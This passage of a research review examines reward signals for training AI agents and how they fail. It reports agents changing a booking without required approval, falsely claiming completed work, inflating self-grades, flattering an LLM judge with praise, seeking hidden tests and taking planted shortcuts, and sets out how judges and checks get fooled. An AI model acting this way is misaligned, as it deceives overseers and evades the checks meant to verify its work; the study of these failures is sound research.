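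Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no checks for each benchmark. Five test for new evidence, such as a product attribute that the task mentions. Five test for invalid actions, such as selecting an option that isn't on the page. The other five test for completed work, such as choosing an option the customer asked for. A program fills in the details of each task, for example "blue" and "medium", and applies the checks to the action and the pages before and after it, so no model judges the steps during training.

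A check earns full credit the first time an action passes it in an attempt and a fifth of that afterwards. If a check for choosing blue is worth 0.2, the first click on blue earns 0.2. Switching to black and back to blue earns another 0.04, so an agent can still gain a little credit by repeating actions. Undoing progress isn't penalized unless it triggers one of the checks for invalid actions. An agent that chooses blue, changes to black and buys the shirt keeps its credit for blue, whereas a potential based on the current page would remove that credit.

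TRCA then sums current and later rewards and compares actions from similar states, as GiGPO does. It treats states as similar if, for example, they show the same product with the same options selected, so it finds more matches than a method that requires identical text. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs. GraphGPO, the strongest competing method, links the states from all attempts into a graph and scores moves by their relation to successful end states.

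| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GraphGPO | 91.7 | 93.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |

TRCA and GraphGPO are effectively tied on ALFWorld, and TRCA leads by about three points on WebShop. The checks helped most when successes were rare. On ALFWorld tasks that involve placing two objects, TRCA reached 69.2 per cent after 3,840 attempts, compared with 46.7 per cent for GRPO after 6,400.

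In DM-PRM, training with an outside judge produced a far better agent than training with a generic rule about valid actions. TRCA's rules specify the objects and operations a task requires, and its 1.5B agent scored about as well on ALFWorld as the agents trained with DM-PRM. The set-ups differ, but task-specific rules may provide much of the judge's benefit.

Writing such rules requires an environment that reports its state clearly. ALFWorld's feedback names every object and shows whether an action worked. In software repair, a program can detect that the agent edited a file, but no simple rule can establish that the edit brought the repair closer to completion.

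### When every step looks valid

An action can pass local checks and still be wrong. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who asks a support agent to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller it was done. A check for completed operations would have rewarded several of these steps.

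ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test environment for such tasks, checks the records an agent leaves behind and rejects wrong, missing or extra changes (Guy, 2026, *One Success Isn't Reliability*). Many failed attempts made valid changes to the records and ended cleanly, so neither the agent's final message nor its individual tool calls reliably indicated success.

Microsoft then used the same check as a training reward with plain GRPO. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the reward is a single pass or fail, so it doesn't assign credit to steps. After 50 training steps, the agent left the hotel booking untouched in all 20 attempts. The number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, out of 507 test tasks.

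PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that the average success rate rose from 51.70 to 60.78 per cent, but the number of tasks the agent solved at least once fell from 453 to 446. Training made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already do and didn't extend its range. This fits Microsoft's choice of 187 training tasks, all of which the original model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. That choice avoids groups with identical rewards but leaves out the tasks the agent never solves.

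The test tasks were not in the training set, though they may resemble the tasks that were. Microsoft's blog described the test tasks as coming from different domains, but the notes published with the training code described them only as new tasks from the same kinds of workflow.

A final-state check covers only the conditions someone wrote into it. For tasks on a computer screen, *VeriCUA* (2026) has a judge list the conditions for success and mark each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the screenshots don't resolve a condition, the judge sends a separate agent to check it in the live environment. In the shop, that agent could open the order page and see which colour the customer will receive. This fills gaps in the evidence, but the size goes unchecked if the judge never lists it as a condition.

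## How well do agents and outside judges recognise real progress?

An agent's improvement is only indirect evidence that its progress signal is accurate. Self-Guide and RePro probably helped their agents largely through the advice the agents wrote for themselves. A signal with many errors can also improve training if the errors average out. A more direct test is to compare the scores with results that the scorer couldn't influence.

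### One agent, three evaluators

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, set an agent to work on a small website with a sign-up page. In each cycle, the agent edited the site to attract more sign-ups, and an evaluator decided whether to keep the edit or restore the previous version. The researchers changed only the evaluator and its feedback, keeping the agent, its tools and its six-cycle limit the same.

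A program simulated visitors and counted how many signed up. The count depended on whether the site had a clear sign-up button, how large the page was, how many steps sign-up took and how long the text was. The agent had no network route to the simulator, so it could change the count only by changing the site.

The first evaluator relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the site's files, the latest edit and its own past verdicts, and was told to reject any edit that lacked supporting evidence. The third kept an edit only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Three runs with each evaluator gave 54 cycles. The counts below follow from the published averages. The site began with 33.3 sign-ups on average.

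| Evaluator | Edits kept, of 18 | Kept edits that lowered sign-ups | Helpful edits rejected | Final sign-ups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
| Judge without access to the simulator | 9 | 4 (44%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 30 of its edits (56 per cent) brought none. This is weaker evidence about self-judgement than it seems, because the first evaluator kept any edit that the agent had actually made and explained, so the agent never had to compare the new site with the old one. An agent told to raise sign-ups will naturally describe its latest edit as a way of raising them.

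The judge's result is more informative, but it covers only 18 edits. The judge kept five of the eight helpful edits and four of the ten harmful ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In one cycle, it kept a styled header and a list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23. In another, removing a verification step increased sign-ups by seven, but the judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified sign-ups. A real business might well agree with the judge, but the simulator counted every sign-up equally.

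On a second task, the agent had to meet five requirements, such as an email field, exactly three sign-up steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge could check all five in the files, and it made no mistakes. The evaluator that trusted the agent's report still made mistakes, and half the edits it kept brought the site no closer to the requirements. Park and Choi conclude that the judge failed on the first task because of limits on what it could observe, not because it lacked ability.

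The contrast supports that conclusion, but the second task was also easier, which could explain some of the difference. The judge only had to count how many of the five requirements the site met, and further edits were useless once it met them all. On the first task, the judge could work out the size of the page and the length of the text, but it couldn't learn from the page how much weight the researchers had given to each. A judge might do better with real customers if it understood them. Park and Choi reply that expert intuition is a poor guide to real customers too, and cite research on online experiments in which about two thirds of plausible ideas failed to improve the target measure.

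When the agent received the simulator's verdict without numbers, the final count was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with numbers. So the benefit seems to come mainly from rejecting bad edits, and much less from telling the agent its score.

The paper is a preliminary draft with one agent model, one judge and three runs per condition. The agent's weights never changed, so the experiment measures how well an evaluator steers a fixed agent and does not directly test training. The researchers also changed their registered definition of an error, which counted only kept edits with exactly zero effect. By that definition, all three evaluators had an error rate of zero on the first task. The new definition is more sensible, since a harmful edit is worse than a useless one, but the paper's main comparison depends on the change.

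### Estimates made after the outcome

Ma and colleagues measured whether progress estimates differ between successful and failed WebShop attempts. At each of the first 15 steps, they subtracted the average estimate in failed attempts from the average in successful ones, then averaged these gaps. The figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Baseline agent, estimates while acting | RePro agent, estimates after the outcome |
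|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.86 | 6.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.11 | 31.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | 19.34 |

Both columns come from trained agents. The baseline agents earned no reward for their estimates. They became competent shoppers, but their estimates were almost useless for predicting whether an attempt would succeed. The 1.5B agent's estimates mostly tracked the step number, which explained about 97 per cent of their variation in both successful and failed attempts. The 7B agent's estimates hardly changed. In over 99 per cent of its attempts, at least half the changes from one step to the next were smaller than one percentage point.

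RePro's agents estimated their progress after reading whether the attempt had succeeded, and the prompt told them that the last step of a success should be near 100. A scorer with that information can separate successful attempts from failed ones without understanding any of the steps, so RePro's larger gaps do not show that its agents had learned to recognise progress as they worked.

Suppose every attempt takes five steps. A scorer that ignores the steps could write 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 after every success and 0 throughout after every failure. The measure repeats an attempt's last estimate until step 15, so the average gap would be

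(0 + 25 + 50 + 75 + 11 × 100) / 15 = 83 points

That is more than twice the largest gap in the table. Accurate estimates could produce a smaller gap, because two attempts that begin with the same good search should get the same estimate until one of them goes wrong.

More surprisingly, the smallest agent's gap was only 6 points when it had access to the outcome. RePro still helped that agent more than it helped the 7B agent, whose gap was three times as large. Three models are too few to prove much, but this fits the earlier suspicion that RePro's gains came mostly from something other than accurate step scores.

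A useful hindsight estimate should also fall where the agent makes a serious mistake. The estimates fell by more than 10 points at some step in 3 per cent of failed attempts for the 1.5B agent, 31 per cent for the 3B agent and 20 per cent for the 7B agent. In some failed attempts no such fall is expected, because the agent never made any progress. But the prompt also included an instruction that values should generally not decrease, which may have hidden some mistakes. Ma and colleagues' comparison leaves out the estimates that RePro's agents wrote while acting, which would be the fairest match for the baseline's estimates.

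### Judging whole attempts

Several groups have tested outside judges against human labels. In the earliest large test for web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 attempts. The most precise of the 12 language-model judges used GPT-4o. Of the attempts it called successful, 69.8 per cent were (its precision), and it found 83.1 per cent of the real successes (its recall). An agent trained on those verdicts would receive about three in ten of its rewards for failed attempts.

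The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8 per cent but identified only 55.9 per cent of the successes that experts recognised. Such checks typically fail when the agent finds a valid solution that the rule's author hadn't anticipated. The judges were much worse at identifying harm than success. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported that an agent's unnecessary actions risked side effects, the experts agreed about 7 per cent of the time.

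Scores are higher in a newer test on phone apps. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judging methods across five language models on 931 attempts. Accuracy ranged from 76.4 to 90.9 per cent, and the best result came from Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots. Human annotators agreed with one another 88.4 per cent of the time before they discussed their differences, so the best judges may be close to the limit of what these labels can measure. The higher scores don't show how much judges have improved since 2025, because the attempts and tasks are different.

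In the same experiments, the simple judge was 2.4 to 7.0 points less accurate when it saw only the final screenshot than when it saw 48. A model trained for the related job of judging web agents was still less accurate on the phone attempts than every judge in the main comparison.

Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at the attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. Among these attempts, the methods rejected 30 successes and accepted 18 failures when they used GPT-5-mini. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they rejected 7 successes and accepted 71 failures. Many of the Qwen errors involved a missed condition, such as the word "nearest" in a request for a car park. The same kind of error could lead a judge to pass an agent that bought the black shirt.

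*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let judges use tools to check an agent's work. For database, file and desktop tasks, a program replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge could then query. For search tasks, the judge could look up facts. With tools, the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, rose by 0.13 but was still only 0.72.

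### Judging single steps

Recognising a successful attempt is easier than recognising which steps contributed to it. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 attempts at tool-using tasks. A step got +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two experts labelled each attempt and agreed on 89.1 per cent of the steps. Twenty language models then labelled the same steps. The table shows a selection of the results.

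| Judge | Steps labelled correctly (%) | First error located (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking (2507 version) | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 |

The scores in the first column make the weaker judges look better than they are. The published statistics imply that about 63 per cent of all steps are labelled +1, so a judge that approved every step would score about 63 per cent. Qwen3-8B matches that score only when it reasons at length, and otherwise falls below it. Most of the agents in research on self-judged progress are this size or smaller. Without training in judgement, such an agent may label its own steps less accurately than a judge that approves every step.

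Part of the difficulty is that the strongest open and closed models both gave +1 too often. They had most trouble with neutral steps, which they often mistook for progress. In the shop, a search that repeats an earlier one is a neutral step, but it looks like progress until the agent learns nothing from the results.

A judge can agree with these labels and still assign credit inaccurately. Fan and colleagues' annotators marked every step that followed from a mistake as −1 until the agent corrected it. Buying the black shirt would therefore get the same label as choosing black, whereas a critic would assign most of the blame to the choice of colour. Locating the first error is closer to what credit assignment needs, and even the best judge got that wrong about a third of the time.

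Training can make a model a better judge. Fan and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on 800 of the labelled attempts, using its accuracy as the reward, and its score on the other 200 rose from 55.3 to 74.6 per cent. The 1,000 attempts cover only 200 tasks, so some of the test tasks may also have appeared in training. The benchmark's 20 models were all prompted general-purpose models, so it has no scores for PRMs trained on agent outcomes, such as the two AgentPRMs.

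A policy's probabilities may also show where errors occurred, without the policy being asked to judge its steps. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores a step from the probabilities that a trained policy and its reference model assign to it, much as iStar does but without training a reward model. In multi-agent systems, this score located the faulty step almost as accurately as a method trained to find it. A policy's probabilities could therefore be useful for judging its steps even when its written progress estimates are poor.

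### Do models favour their own work?

Two common explanations for poor self-judgement are that a model favours its own output and that it lacks the evidence to judge. They lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer uses another judge instead of the agent.

| Replacement judge | If bias toward its own output is the cause | If missing evidence is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Another model of similar ability, same transcript | Clearly more accurate | No more accurate |
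| A fresh copy of the agent's model, same transcript | Little better | No more accurate |
| The agent's own model, with access to the environment | Still too generous | Clearly more accurate |

The evidence that models favour their own work comes mainly from short texts. Park and Choi cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models can recognise their own writing and that the models better at recognising it also favour it more. An agent's attempt differs from these texts because much of it consists of clicks and the environment's responses.

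Wang and colleagues tested for the same bias on phone tasks, where two of their judge models had also acted as agents. They compared how often each judge wrongly accepted failures by its own model family and by others, adjusting for the fact that some agents' failures are harder to spot. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was harsher on its own family, wrongly accepting its failures 8.8 points less often. GPT-5-mini was 2.1 points more lenient towards its own family, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −3.4 to 7.8, so the true difference may well be zero.

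This is good evidence that self-preference isn't universal when models judge agents, but it covers only two models. Several of the judging methods show the judge mainly screenshots and actions, with little of the agent's prose, so the judge has less style to recognise. The judges also started with a clean context, whereas an agent in the middle of a task rereads its own earlier statements. If it has wrongly written that it selected the colour, it may go on believing so. Having a fresh copy of the same model judge progress could help with that problem even if the model doesn't favour its own work.

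### Evidence that judges don't use

Missing evidence explains much of the judges' error. This is consistent with findings that the judge struggled with the simulated visitors, that extra screenshots helped, and that judges did better when they could query the environment. But judges also misread evidence they already have.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that reported completing an action when the records showed otherwise. Of 1,730 failed attempts, 36 per cent ended with a false claim of this kind. The share was 45 per cent in airline tasks and 47 to 48 per cent in retail, but only 3 per cent in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could also check the state of the system. Only the telecom tasks had that feature, so other differences between the tasks may explain the lower figure. The model with the highest share, at 79 per cent,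 was Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so reasoning at length did not prevent false claims.

Five language models then tried to tell false claims of success from real successes. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.576 with the full transcript and 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's final message. Removing that message helped four of the five judges, which suggests that the agent's confident ending misled them. Sonnet scored 0.632, no improvement on 0.640, when it had the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent had never seen.

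A much simpler program, based on the frequency of words and word pairs, did better with the same transcripts, scoring about 0.85 on tasks that weren't in its training data. This suggests the transcripts contain clues that the judges missed. The comparison favours the program somewhat, because Advani identified false claims partly by their confident wording, while real successes could end in any words. The program still scored 0.92 when the final message was removed, but some of the tasks in that test were also in its training data.

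Advani also reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, and treats this as a second failure. The score is weak evidence that the judges did badly, because the test compared agents that falsely claimed success with agents that admitted failure. Every attempt had failed, so a perfect judge would give both groups the same verdict and score about 0.5.

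Better instructions seem to help judges only a little. A checklist of things to verify did not raise Sonnet's score on the customer-service tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) found that rewriting a code-quality judge's rubric soon stopped improving its agreement with the reference scores, although a model had supplied most of those scores. Models newer than those tested will probably read transcripts better, but they still can't use information that wasn't recorded.

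Lack of skill is therefore a third possible explanation for poor self-judgement, alongside bias and missing evidence. If so, a separate judge should help when it is more capable than the agent, even if both see the same transcript and neither favours its own work. The step-labelling results support this for small agents. A developer training a 4B agent could expect more accurate step labels from a much stronger outside model. If the agent is already as capable as any available judge, using a separate judge alone helps less, and giving the judge access to the environment is more promising.

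An outside judge that reads the agent's own account can still repeat its errors. Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests and the tools' replies. Three of the five judges improved and two got worse, so removing the agent's words isn't a reliable fix.

None of these experiments fully separates the three causes. Park and Choi's judge differed from the agent in ability as well as in what it read, and Wang and colleagues' test of self-preference didn't vary access to the environment. A cleaner test would have one model judge its own attempts and those of an equally capable model, both with and without seeing the final state. It would then repeat the comparison as training changes the judging model's weights.

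## How can each kind of signal be gamed?

A scorer can be accurate on ordinary attempts and still fail once an agent trains on its scores. Suppose it judges 9,999 kinds of behaviour correctly but gives full marks to one useless kind. A test on ordinary attempts would probably miss the error. But if the agent happens to try the useless behaviour during training, the high score makes that behaviour more likely, and the agent may end up producing little else. How easily this happens depends on how training converts the signal into reward.

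### Labels that pay by the turn

When the labels have full weight, Self-Guide adds 0.1 to an attempt's reward for every positive label the agent gives itself. Fifty positive labels add 5, while real success is worth 1. The table shows what GRPO would do with four attempts at a household chore if the agent gave itself as many positive labels as possible in one of them.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Label sum | Total | Advantage |
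|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 5 turns, all labels positive | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.06 |
| Fails after 50 turns, all labels positive | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | +1.65 |
| Fails, all labels neutral (two attempts) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 each |

GRPO strongly reinforces the long failure and slightly discourages the only success. Sixteen positive labels are enough for a failure to outrank the five-turn success. The agent can collect these labels without lying, because a positive label is also correct for a step that gathers information, and the agent can usually find another cupboard to open.

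If the agent inflates its labels equally in every attempt, the inflation cancels out. Four five-turn attempts with only positive labels each gain 0.5, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. The labels then do no harm, but they no longer distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones. Inflation therefore gives an attempt an advantage only if its labels are more inflated than those of other attempts, or if it is longer. If four failed attempts last 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns and every turn is labelled positive, their advantages are −0.93, −0.64, −0.07 and +1.65, so training favours the longest failed attempt.

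A developer could remove the reward for length by averaging the labels instead of adding them. The bonus would then stay between −0.1 and 0.1, and no failure could outrank a success.

These results follow from the formula. In the runs Wang and colleagues published, Self-Guide raised success rates, and its weight schedule kept the label reward at zero for more than half of training. Rewarding the labels from the start hurt the agent on WebShop, which either inflated labels or honest mistakes by the agent could explain.

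### Two reports that only have to agree

RePro rewards changes in estimated progress, which limits what an agent can gain by exaggerating. The changes add up to the last estimate minus the first, so the progress term can total at most 0.1 over an attempt of any length. An agent that reports 90 per cent, drops to 20 and returns to 90 gains nothing extra.

RePro's other terms mostly reward agreement between the estimates an agent writes while acting and those it writes afterwards. The same policy writes both, so they can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the shopping agent buys the black shirt and fails. It could report its progress in three ways.

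| Agent | Estimates while acting (%) | Estimates in hindsight (%) | RePro's added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices its mistake only afterwards | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0, 20, 40, 10, 10 | 0.29 |
| Notices its mistake at once | 0, 20, 40, 10, 10 | 0, 20, 40, 10, 10 | 0.61 |
| Writes the same rising series every time | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0.70 |

A failed attempt scores highest when it reports the fixed series of estimates. RePro checks whether the last estimate made while acting is near 100 per cent after a success, but has no matching check after a failure. As with the progress term, these differences could matter mainly when every attempt fails.

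Nobody has shown that RePro's agents learned this trick. For the smallest agent that Ma and colleagues trained, the average hindsight estimates for successes and failures differed by only six points. A fixed series of estimates would produce roughly that gap, but so would a model that is bad at judging its work.

### When the grade is the whole reward

Models have been observed inflating their self-grades. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answer questions under three conditions. In the first, the models graded their own answers from 0 to 1, and the grade was the reward. In the second, they still graded themselves, but the reward was the answer's real score. In the third, they gave no grade.

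If an agent's honest grades for its own work average 0.2, always claiming a grade of 1 earns it an average of 0.8 more reward, whatever its answers are. Researchers use the word *wireheading* for this kind of reward hacking, in which an agent manipulates the measurement of its work.

When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own one-sentence news summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its real score stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, its real score was about 0.20. The real score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so even a good summary scores well below 1. Inflation, the average grade minus the average real score, was about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for deciding whether a film review was positive. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic even while getting about 75 per cent of the answers right.

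Overconfidence accounts for much of the gap on summaries, since inflation was still about 0.55 when the grades had no effect on reward. The incentive added the remaining 0.37. The experiment isolates this effect well because the grading prompt was the same in both conditions. However, the setup is a harsher test than Self-Guide or RePro, because both keep the real outcome in the reward. Each task also took a single response, so the experiment doesn't measure how inflation builds up over a long attempt.

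A critic is harder for the policy to exploit because it is trained to predict real outcomes. If a turn reaches a promising-looking page in an attempt that later fails, that turn may still earn undeserved credit, but the next update to the critic lowers its prediction for similar pages.

### Why harmless steps pay

A policy that trains on a PRM can't write its own score, but it can choose what kind of steps to write. The usual objective adds up the scores of all future steps, so any step with a positive score is worth adding. For example, if restating the problem scores 0.8, each restatement adds 0.8 to the total. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called PURE, which values a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead. The paper covers mathematics, but the arithmetic applies to any series of step scores.

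| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Correct, plus ten restatements | the same, and 0.8 ten times | 10.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, plus ten restatements | 0.8, −0.6, −0.2, and 0.8 ten times | 8.0 | −0.6 |
| Ten restatements, no solution | 0.8 ten times | 8.0 | 0.8 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded wrong solution far above the short correct one. If each solution's score is its lowest step score instead, padding doesn't raise the score and the wrong solution comes last.

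PURE doesn't need a new training algorithm. It replaces each step score rᵢ with

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and leaves the rest of the code alone. The fraction is a weight that grows as the score falls. At a temperature T of 0.1, the value used in most of the experiments, the step that scored −0.6 keeps about 98 per cent of the total weight. The worst step and those before it get a return close to its score, and the steps after it get a return close to zero.

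Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using scores from a PRM trained on human labels. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30 per cent on five sets of mathematics problems, down from 39.5 before training. It had learned to write preliminary thoughts and never solve the problem, because the PRM scored the thoughts higher than the solution steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

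With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The paper gives the resulting model's average score as 49.3 per cent, but the five scores it lists average 48.3, the same as for a model trained only on checked answers. The PRM's advantage was speed, as the model trained with it reached the same accuracy on one of the five sets in about 30 per cent as many steps.

As the last row of the table shows, the minimum rule scores ten restatements with no solution higher than the correct answer, because none of the steps is bad. Similarly, around training step 270, the policy began to write empty answers, or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday", and the PRM's scores rose while real accuracy fell sharply. The PRM scores each step from left to right, without information about whether anything follows, so it did not penalize a harmless first line with no solution after it.

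The policy also exploited the definition of a step. In one variant, the baseline penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. An agent has less freedom to do this because the environment's replies divide its work into turns, but it can still pack several commands into one turn.

### Reward models that fall behind the policy

*Overoptimisation* of a reward model means that the policy's score keeps rising after the real quality of its work has begun to fall. PURE's failure at step 270 is an example, and the success rate of one of Choudhury's agents fell 12 points in the same way. A reward model learns from attempts by an earlier version of the policy or by another model. As the policy changes, its attempts look less like that data, and training steers it towards attempts that the reward model overrates. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning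 with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), finds that PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking in this kind of training because their step scores are noisy, and that outcome-level rewards can do better. It also finds that many reward models generalise poorly to new kinds of problem or reasoning formats.

The usual remedy is to keep updating the reward model on the policy's latest attempts, as iStar does throughout training and Choudhury does between rounds. Cheng and colleagues also call for this, although they kept their own PRM fixed. Updating helps only if the new labels come from a reliable source. If a policy has learned to earn reward by writing "Happy Birthday", new labels from the old PRM would preserve the error, but a label from the real outcome would correct it.

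Cheng and colleagues tested a lighter safeguard, checking the final answers to only 800 of the 8,000 training problems. With the minimum rule, this kept training stable and raised the reported average to 53.3 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four sets, the average rose by only 0.6 points. The stability is therefore better evidence that checking answers helps than the higher score is.

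### Persuading a judge

A language-model judge reads what the policy writes, so the policy can try to influence it directly. Alibaba's Qwen team saw this happen while training *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that imitates the environments agents work in, for example by predicting what a real terminal would print after a given command. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and the reward was the average rating multiplied by five.

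The policy learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its ratings rose, but the predictions were no closer to what the environment would have returned. Confident closing messages from customer-service agents had also misled judges, but those agents weren't training on the judges' verdicts.

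The team responded with three measures. A program extracts only the predicted output, so the judge never reads the policy's reasoning. The judge's instructions separate content that has one right answer from content that doesn't, and require an exact match for the first kind, so praise earns no points there. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives either 0 or 25 points. The judge's score and the program's score are weighted 9 to 1.

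That ratio gives the judge's rating most of the weight. If it applies to the two scores of a single prediction, praise that lifts the average rating from 3 to 4 gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, while failing the program's check loses 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. The check alone wouldn't remove the incentive to use praise. The other two measures matter more in such cases because they reduce what the policy can gain from praise.

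An optimiser can also bypass the judge. Wahi ran a loop in which a language model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to reference scores. This optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the evaluation program silently filled in a 3 for each one. Because the reference scores averaged close to 3, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the empty rubric as an improvement. The loop changed only prompts, but training model weights on the same score would have reinforced the same mistake.

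### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent may be able to pass a test suite without solving the problem, even though praise cannot change the test results. In training for coding tasks, GLM-5.2 tried to obtain solutions or hidden tests more often than its predecessor did, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) added a rule-based filter that flags suspicious actions and a language-model judge that decides whether a flagged action was an attempt to cheat. If it was, the system blocks only that action, returns a dummy reply and lets the agent continue the task. Aborting these runs would have made training less stable.

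The judge is needed because rules alone flag too much. In an analysis for *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent, rules flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts. A judge that could see the real solution confirmed only 31 of the 546 (5.7 per cent) as attempts to cheat. Many of the false alarms came from legitimate work, such as debugging or adding new tests. None of the attempts to cheat succeeded, partly because the test set-up kept agents from altering the tests.

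Check results can greatly overstate agents' ability. In one of Wahi's systems, agents passed 100 per cent of the cases when they could read cached answers left in their environment, but about 68 per cent when they couldn't. Wahi's main remedy was to run the agents in an environment without the answers. He also planted cases that agents could pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score would be evidence of cheating. Any change to the agents' prompts also had to pass fixed mechanical checks, which a judge's approval couldn't override.

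Z.ai used agents to build some of the graders for GLM-5.3, so the graders themselves needed checking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a grader's verdict counted only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. This check catches graders that pass or fail everything. It may miss a grader that accepts a solution that looks finished but evades the task.

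Developers can measure how readily models take shortcuts by planting some. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added shortcuts to 21 text games so that a program could detect their use with certainty. Twelve models took a shortcut in 17.2 per cent of trajectories on average, with rates from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Harder tasks led to more shortcuts in most of the games and models in which the paper tested the effect of difficulty. Explicitly forbidding shortcuts reduced their use but did not eliminate it. Over a series of word games with a shared memory, a model that had taken a shortcut once almost always did so again.

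*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and reports much higher rates, from 20.8 per cent for a Kimi model to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus. The Kimi figure is low partly because the agent didn't engage with the task in some runs. In the runs where it did, the rate was 46.8 per cent. Language-model judges classified the runs, so these figures are less certain than those from the games. A rule about valid improvements cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent but made no clear difference for most of the other models.

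Neither benchmark trains the models, but training can reinforce shortcuts even when they are rare. On a hard task, eight honest attempts may all fail and give GRPO nothing to reinforce. If one of the eight finds the hidden answer instead, it gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +2.65, while each honest attempt gets an advantage of about −0.38. A single hack therefore has the greatest effect on hard tasks, where an honest agent learns least.

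A verifier can also accept work that is correct but harmful to learn from. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM scores, and the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The verifier passed them, and training collapsed within five updates. Using a repetition detector to give such answers a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

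### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Many of these countermeasures depend on someone noticing the hack. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which doesn't, at least for hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits each action only with its own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may base this estimate on any forecast, but not on the action's actual result.

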